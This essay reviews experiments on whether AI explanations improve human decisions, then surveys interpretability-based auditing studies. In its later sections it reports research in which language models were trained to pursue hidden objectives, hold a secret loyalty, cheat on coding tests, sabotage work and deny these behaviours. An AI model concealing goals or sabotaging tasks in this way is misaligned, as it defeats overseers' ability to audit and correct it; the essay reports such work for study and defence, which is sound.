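Guo and colleagues applied the method to law-school admission questions from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the advice somewhat more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by ever siding with the person, which made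 the experiment a poor test of complementarity.

In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. When they answered before seeing the advice, reliance loss was lower, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first may therefore stop people from deferring too much without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The ranking of these losses is more certain than their sizes. Nearly every case was unique, so the main analysis exaggerates how much better people could have done, for the same reason as with unique X-rays. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. The method also assumes that people end up with either their own answer or the model's, so it doesn't suit estimates such as prices, where people often settle on a value between the two.

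### Letting people say "I don't know"

Most of these scores assume that people have to answer. At work, a physician can order another test and a fraud analyst can pass a case to a colleague. If a trial doesn't allow this, people who would have deferred must guess, and the evaluator can't see whether advice leads them to make a decision when they should defer.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which people could always decline to answer. The 3,132 participants each got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined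 6% and 3% of the time.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off on average only if they had a better than even chance of being right. The table shows these participants' results. The wrong answers and average payoffs are calculated from the published shares.

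| Experiment and condition | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no AI | 33% | 46% | 21% | −1.3 cents |
| 2, AI on request | 17% | 81% | 2% | −6.4 cents |
| 3, no AI | 27% | 32% | 41% | −0.5 cents |
| 3, AI on request | 16% | 76% | 8% | −6.0 cents |
| 4, no AI | 27% | 34% | 39% | −0.7 cents |
| 4, AI shown automatically | 14% | 79% | 7% | −6.5 cents |

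Scoring decisions by accuracy alone would understate the harm. In the third experiment, access to AI reduced right answers by 11 points and increased wrong answers by 44, because people also answered questions they would otherwise have skipped. People were also more confident with AI. In the second experiment, among participants who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

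Payment helped a little. In the second and third experiments, people with AI asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when they had money at stake. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

Because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong, these results don't show whether AI advice helps on average. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't delegating sensibly, since the advice was bad. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions, and someone who has usually found AI reliable could reasonably accept its answer. The experiments also don't show whether the drop in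 declining to answer would be as large if the advice were usually right, in which case answering more often could be an improvement.

An evaluator can find out by letting people answer "I don't know" in a trial with a realistic mix of right and wrong advice. The results should give the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately for right advice and for wrong advice. Declining also needs its own payoff, such as the cost of a second opinion. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and declining scores −0.5, people should answer only when their chance of being right is above 70%.

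## What experiments on explanations have found

In most experiments, people who see a model's recommendation with an explanation decide better than people who work alone. They seldom decide better than people who see only the recommendation. In several of the exceptions, the explanation made the model's answer easier to check.

### When the model is far better than its users

Many early experiments paired people with a much more accurate model. The experiment on fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, is one example. In another, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, crowd workers estimated house prices with the help of regression models that showed which features mattered most. Bansal and colleagues set the results of such experiments beside the models' own scores:

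| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Team with explanations | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how far the team's score moved from the person's towards the model's. Someone who accepts advice at random will, on average, score a weighted average of the two accuracies, so people could have reached the scores in the table by accepting most of the advice at random. They would have scored higher by accepting all of it. They may have had some ability to spot errors, because other patterns of acceptance lead to the same scores.

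In Lai and Tan's experiment, people made better decisions when they saw highlighted words with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, but a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues showed that random highlights produced much of the same gain.

### When the model and its users are about equally good

A user can add little to a model that is right far more often than the user, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. The model was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, while people in pilot studies had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. On 20 law-school admission questions, the model scored 65%, compared with 67% for people in the pilot studies. The studies had 1,626 participants in total.

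Some participants saw highlights only for the model's top answer, while others saw them for both possible answers. Highlighted words can't convey a logical argument, so for the law questions the researchers wrote short justifications, partly adapted from a test-preparation book.

Every group with AI help achieved complementarity, including the people who saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Compared with working alone, that help raised accuracy by 20.1% on the law questions but only 2.2% on the book reviews. None of the explanations improved significantly on the confidence score.

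This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on books were easy to notice, and that participants who had seen a few obvious ones relied on the model less. If so, whether an explanation misleads people depends partly on which mistakes the model makes.

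The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for both answers when the model's confidence was low and only for the model's predicted answer otherwise. People agreed with the model less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. For each kind of review, the less confident half of the predictions contained seven of the eight errors, which seemed a good reason to encourage doubt there. However, the other 18 of the 25 predictions in that half were right, so general distrust would lose more right answers than it gained unless people could tell which seven to doubt.

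### What the average experiment found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a much larger literature. From 5,126 papers they selected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effect sizes. (Guo and colleagues cite it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which overstates the number of independent results.)

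On average, people working with a model did worse than the better of the person and the model alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither showing an explanation nor showing the model's confidence significantly changed this gap. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on both.

That conclusion needs some care because the analysis compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups may differ in their tasks, models and participants. An average near zero can also result from some explanations helping and others harming. The results varied far more than chance would produce, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than with others. Their finding is good evidence against expecting an arbitrary explanation to help,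 but much weaker evidence about a particular explanation for a particular task.

Other features of the experiments mattered more, including whether people or the model did better alone. When people did better, the team of people and model beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the model did better, the team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of it.

Results also varied by type of task. Teams fell 0.27 short when choosing from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. The gain on creative tasks was not, since it rested on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval ranged from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.48.

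Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most decision experiments, the person and the model each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

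All of these experiments predate current models. The same researchers' 2026 analysis of generative AI gives no sign that the shortfall has shrunk.

### Clinicians

Explanations have not reliably improved clinicians' decisions either, even though clinicians know enough to judge many explanations that a crowd worker could not understand. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and made one in three wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

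Clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with the recommendations. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation. Correct recommendations raised their score to 0.384, which was not a significant gain, and incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299.

Jacobs and colleagues tested two real explanations. One listed four features of the patient's history that contributed to the recommendation, and the other gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favoring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. When the recommendation was wrong, only the clinicians who saw the patient's features scored significantly below their unaided level. Their average score was 0.262 (confidence interval 0.214 to 0.310), compared with 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) for wrong recommendations without any explanation. Because these intervals overlap so much, the result doesn't show that the features made bad advice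 more harmful.

Correct advice had only a small effect, which suggests that many clinicians paid little attention to it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The study's design may have encouraged this inattention. Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn how reliable any model was. Each screen also listed several reasonable drugs besides the recommended one.

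A larger randomized trial, run in 2022 and 2023, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, as regulators had hoped. In 13 US states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an image-based explanation.

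Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would offset less than two-thirds of the loss, so explanations of this kind would be a poor safeguard.

More recent results are mixed. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with both the prediction and a saliency map. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with and without explanations. The table shows the effect of adding explanations to predictions in these two studies and the two earlier ones.

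| Decision | Clinicians | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant, right advice | 220 | 0.394 | 0.397 (features), 0.390 (rules) |
| Antidepressant, wrong advice | 220 | 0.298 | 0.262 (features), 0.327 (rules) |
| Cause of breathing failure, ordinary model | 457 | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Cause of breathing failure, biased model | 457 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain MRI | 35 | 87.7% | 88.5% |
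| Melanoma | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The average gain for melanoma was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

By contrast, a August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). Participants also relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. An evaluator who finds a gain in one hospital department therefore shouldn't assume that the same method will help in another.

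### Written explanations from language models

When Bansal and colleagues ran their experiment, they could not find an automated method that gave reasonable explanations for law questions. Language models now write fluent arguments for any answer, including a wrong one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such arguments on students in the three experiments of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*.

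The first experiment used visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a missing panel from the pattern in the others. For each puzzle, 27 master's students answered alone, then saw a model's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, or a heat map from a network trained on such puzzles. The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the prediction, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

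In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. The researchers picked puzzles so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. The groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. When the model was wrong, students who saw its estimated probability for each option found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read a rationale.

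The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported this difference in error recovery as statistically significant. The August revision gives a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and makes a weaker claim. Crossing the cut-off is little reason to change one's view of the result. The design gives more reason for doubt, because each student saw only four wrong predictions, and the rationales and the probabilities came from different models, so the two groups had to catch different kinds of mistakes.

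Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, which used law-school admission questions. ChatGPT-5 made the predictions, again six right and four wrong, and 80 students took part.

| What students saw | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
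| With the model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped students both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. The group that saw explanations was the only one to score above the model's 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a verbal argument with a verbal question, whereas they have to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But the model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities also differed between the experiments. On the law questions, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of its mistakes.

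The advantage over the expert's explanations is also hard to interpret. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences, so they may have contained less of the argument. Because no group answered the law questions without AI, the experiment can't show complementarity.

The result also depends on the model's 40% error rate. Suppose students accepted right advice and corrected wrong advice at the same rates with a better model. If that model were right 95% of the time, the students would be right on 0.95 × 89.2% + 0.05 × 47.5% = 87.1% of questions, well below the model's 95%. They would outperform the model only if its accuracy were under about 81%. Above that, the explanations would still be useful to someone who has to make the decision personally, but they would not justify keeping a person in the process.

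An earlier experiment on the same type of question, described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), was less encouraging. A language model's responses improved people's accuracy by 10%, but people still scored 4% lower than the model, even though the experimenters had made its responses equally likely to be right or wrong. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis of the question. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer it supports.

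Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step rationales helped radiologists more than a plain diagnosis did, but each group had only 23 to 30 participants, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed people under more realistic pressure. They ran a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players, who chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, partly because the organizers had commissioned questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses.

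Agreement with an AI was a particular danger. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other teammate's right answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question seemed to help, since players who saw one abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. However, Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random. An AI may cite clues more often when the question is easy or the AI's answer is right, and either could explain the difference. The features of an explanation that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning, also differed from those that won players' trust, such as quotations.

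### When checking costs less than doing the task

People often have a sensible reason to ignore an explanation, because reading it takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as partly a choice in which people weigh that effort against the benefits.

Suppose a right answer to a yes-or-no question earns $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts the advice without thinking earns 80 cents on average. Working out the answer unaided guarantees the dollar but takes effort that the person would give up 30 cents to avoid, which leaves 70 cents. If the explanation lets the person check the advice reliably and reduces that effort to the equivalent of 10 cents, checking leaves 90 cents and is the best choice. If the explanation is so hard to follow that the effort of checking is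 equivalent to 25 cents, checking leaves only 75 cents, and the person does better to accept the advice without checking.

The experiments matched what this reasoning predicts. On harder tasks, people who saw explanations used them more and accepted less wrong advice than people who saw only predictions. Overreliance rose when the researchers made explanations harder to understand and fell when they paid a larger bonus for right answers. In the example, doubling the reward to $2 makes even the difficult explanation worth reading, because checking then leaves $1.75, while accepting the advice blindly leaves $1.60. People were also willing to give up some money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

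Highlights may have helped so little with beer reviews partly because the task was already quick. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so an explanation could save them little work.

Marks on a medical scan can save physicians work by showing them where to look. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the image. The annotations reduced underreliance on the AI and improved diagnoses, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding.

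*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For someone who is right on 80% of scans alone, that would mean about 88%. This figure includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations. It also leaves out the 20% of cases in which the advice was wrong, so annotations that merely persuaded people to accept all advice would also have raised this figure. The fall in underreliance is more direct evidence about the annotations, because people can underrely only when they have advice to reject.

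Gaube and colleagues also found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. This is partly because participants had four chances to reject right advice for each chance to accept wrong advice. The finding is still useful for a hospital whose model is usually right, since it would face a similar imbalance, but it would not apply to a model that is often wrong. The annotations also did not clearly save time. People read a scan 1.81 seconds faster with right, annotated advice than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

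### The dispute over verifiability

Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer, and that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation. A radiologist who sees an outline around a suspected bleed can check that spot for blood, but no explanation lets a judge check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year.

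This claim fits many of the disappointing results. A list of words that made a hotel review look fake does not let the reader confirm that it is fake, and a list of patient features does not show which antidepressant will work. The claim also fits the results on the law questions, where a student can follow a written argument and find the step that fails.

Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability is different from usefulness and isn't required for it. They argue that Fok and Weld consider only what an explanation directly reveals about the right answer, and ignore how it relates to the prediction and to everything else the person can see. An explanation that reveals almost nothing by itself may still direct people to information they already have. Even a general statement about the model's accuracy that is the same for every case could help by prompting people to use their own knowledge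 when the model is unreliable.

A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Working alone, a physician is right about 70% of patients. Her model is right about only 40% of the fifth of patients who take a drug that slows the heart, because its inputs don't include the drug, and about 90% of the rest. If she accepts all its advice, she is right about 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of patients. An explanation then shows her that the model relies heavily on heart rate. Because she knows who takes the drug, she can tell when to doubt the model and decides those cases herself. Her accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%, although she hasn't verified any of the model's predictions.

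Fok and Weld could answer that the physician has verified the predictions in a weaker sense, because she now knows which ones are more likely to be wrong. If "verify" includes any improvement in judging whether advice is right, their claim is hard to refute, but it means little more than that explanations help people who can use them to tell good advice from bad. The claim is more informative if "verify" means confirming a particular answer, but then the physician is a counterexample. This stricter version is still a helpful rule of thumb, because it is easier to see how an explanation could work when it lets people confirm an answer than when it depends on what they happen to know.

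Explanations can also raise accuracy by making people accept more advice from a model that is much better than they are at the task, even if they don't verify the advice or use their own knowledge. Random highlights seem to have had this effect with the hotel reviews.

The experiments so far do not settle the dispute. The students who read ChatGPT-5's arguments may have verified them step by step, or the arguments may have drawn their attention to a sentence in the question that they had skimmed. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving all participants the same explanations but varying what they know about the case. If the explanations help only people with the extra knowledge, and those people still can't confirm individual answers, Guo and colleagues are right about that task.

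## Testing interpretability tools by what investigators find with them

Some explanations are for people who have to judge the model itself. Before a company releases a language model, an auditor may search it for hidden flaws, such as a tendency to favor one country's interests or to fake the results of a programming task. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, provides tools for this search. By the standard used so far, such a tool is good if it helps auditors find more real flaws or raise fewer false alarms.

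One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. It learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so an auditor might learn that a feature for government regulation was active while the model answered a question.

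Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to check investigators' findings against, so researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) would rate highly, even if users would not want it. They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Four teams then searched for the objective. The three teams with access to the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that define it) succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

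The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other tools, but the comparison can't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Those teams had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data can turn up clues to an objective without any look inside the model. Even the benefit of the extra access is uncertain. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Testing the autoencoder's contribution would require many more teams, with some given everything except that tool.

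Such a test is hard to run with people, because few have the necessary skills and auditors can't play the same game again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, a language model that can hold conversations with the target and use other tools by itself. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. However, they used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rates may not carry over to other models.

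### Comparing tools on many planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 56 target models. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, by training each model either on conversations that showed the behavior or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit its behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

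The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, now an old model. It could always converse with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Planted behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
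| Many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once and return all the target's responses, without looking inside the target. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone. Some of the tools' advantage may therefore come from extra computation, because the limit on investigation length did not count their output.

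The effect of tools that look inside the model depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target, although they helped with particular flaws. In one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 attempts without them and 8 of 16 with them. With either of two tools that only generate prompts, it found the flaw in 15 of 16.

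Tools that do well by themselves often fail to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool alone by giving its output to a language model and asking it to guess the behavior, or by checking whether the output contained strong evidence. Some tools that passed these tests did not raise the agent's success rate. They give three reasons:

- The agent may not use the tool. It never tried the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it.
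- The tool may distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often and missed flaws that it would normally have found.
- The agent may not see what the evidence means. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

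All 56 models in the benchmark had a planted flaw, so it doesn't measure how often investigators would raise false alarms about sound models. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw, and an auditor detects 58% of flawed models but also raises an alarm about 20% of sound ones. Only about 13% of the alarms would be correct. An auditor who has to recommend for or against release needs a test that includes models without planted flaws.

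The AI company Anthropic ran a small test of this kind in January 2026. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work, and correctly identified those three. Someone who knew there were three and guessed at random would have had a one in ten chance of picking them. Anthropic had not trained these models to hide the sabotage. The test also evaluated a whole audit, so it provides little evidence about any single tool.

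### Whether planted flaws are realistic

A tool that finds planted flaws may be detecting traces of how they were planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied greatly by training method.

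The habits were often hardest to find when the researchers had blended them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. They were also hard to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders produced so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports a correlation between measures of a planted-flaw model's realism and how well auditing tools work on it, but doesn't show that realism causes the difference.

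In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for odd behavior instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

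Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe them in words. The researchers chose these tools because the tools had helped investigators find planted flaws.

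None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the predictor ranked a true claim above a false one. For Gemma 3, the tools changed that rate by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across settings, and every change was within its margin of error. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results.

Their explanation is that a planted flaw tends to show up in the activations even when the conversation has nothing to do with it. If a model has learned not to reveal a secret word, for example, the investigator can look for a concept that appears inside the model but nowhere in the text. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the text, but the investigator doesn't know how the two are connected. For edits that did change the behavior, the descriptions in words explicitly stated that connection in only 0.6% of cases.

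This tests predictions of a model's behavior, which are only a proxy for auditing. Anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, so the tools may be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The test also didn't let the predictor change the activations, which excludes methods that rely on doing so. Still, if a tool can't help with causes that are easy to check, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones.

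Defenders of these tools often say that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for investigators to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They gave two older language models only a description of the behavior and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but the result suggests that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than coming up with them.

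### A simulated audit

When a tool doesn't help, either its output lacks the necessary information or the investigator fails to use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman showed how to tell these two cases apart by applying their three values of an explanation to an audit. They trained one model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. The investigator saw a text and a continuation by one of the two models, and had to say whether that model had learned from toxic comments. In some conditions the investigator also saw labels for the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder.

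| Features shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

The information available to an ideal reasoner stopped increasing after three features. Those three features alone provided about 96% of the value of all the information in the task. The investigator gained at most 4 percentage points of accuracy and remained far below what was possible, so its main problem was using the information. Its accuracy kept rising after the third feature, perhaps because repetition made the evidence easier to notice.

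However, the "human" investigator in this demonstration was a language model, Qwen3-14B, prompted to act as a security analyst. The results are therefore not evidence about how people use such features. The same model also wrote the feature labels.

In an audit, unlike in the medical examples, an explanation can give even an ideal reasoner new information. The unknown state is a fact about the model. The features come from inside that model, so they can reveal something the conversation does not, unless the reasoner can already inspect the weights.

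### Teaching chess grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. It measured how well the grandmasters decided after the model's help was gone, whereas most trials of explanations measure decisions made with the explanation on the screen.

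The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its chosen line of play from inferior ones. They kept the directions whose ideas seemed to be missing from human games and could help another AI system that didn't know them choose AlphaZero's moves. For each remaining idea, they selected chess positions where it was important.

Four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of these positions. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and its calculations, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas to them in words. In one position, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a particular square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to that square. The pawn advance left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice possible.

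| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 afterwards, a gain of 21 percentage points. The margin of error is about 18 points, even assuming the answers are independent.

All four players improved, but the study had no comparison group. The second set of positions may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect unusual moves in general. A group that studied AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions would have shown whether the extracted ideas mattered. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable when the program is so much stronger than the players, but it isn't the same as winning more games. This scoring may also understate what they learned, since in the final round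 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played another.

### Is usefulness the right standard?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of their work to judge by such tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer models. The team recommends choosing a proxy task for a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It recommends developing a more complex method only if those fail. The team still supports some curiosity-driven work, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then check the results on a task.

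*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by the team's leader, Nanda (2025), supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested. Simply adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better there than more complex methods. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him, Nanda also sees no path to the alternative of deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

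One reply is that understanding can be valuable before anyone has a task to measure it by. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. This is a good argument against requiring every project to have a planned application. It helps less in choosing between projects, because plenty of research with no foreseeable use never turned out to be useful.

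*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing tools that look inside a model with simpler methods. Such tools take a lot of work to build, and if they have to beat methods that don't, only the research that wins will survive, whether or not it produced any understanding. The results from *AuditBench* give this objection some support. Having the target model continue unfinished texts worked best on models whose flaws the researchers had planted by training on documents, which are also plain text. A research group that abandoned every tool that lost to this method might be responding to how the flaws were planted.

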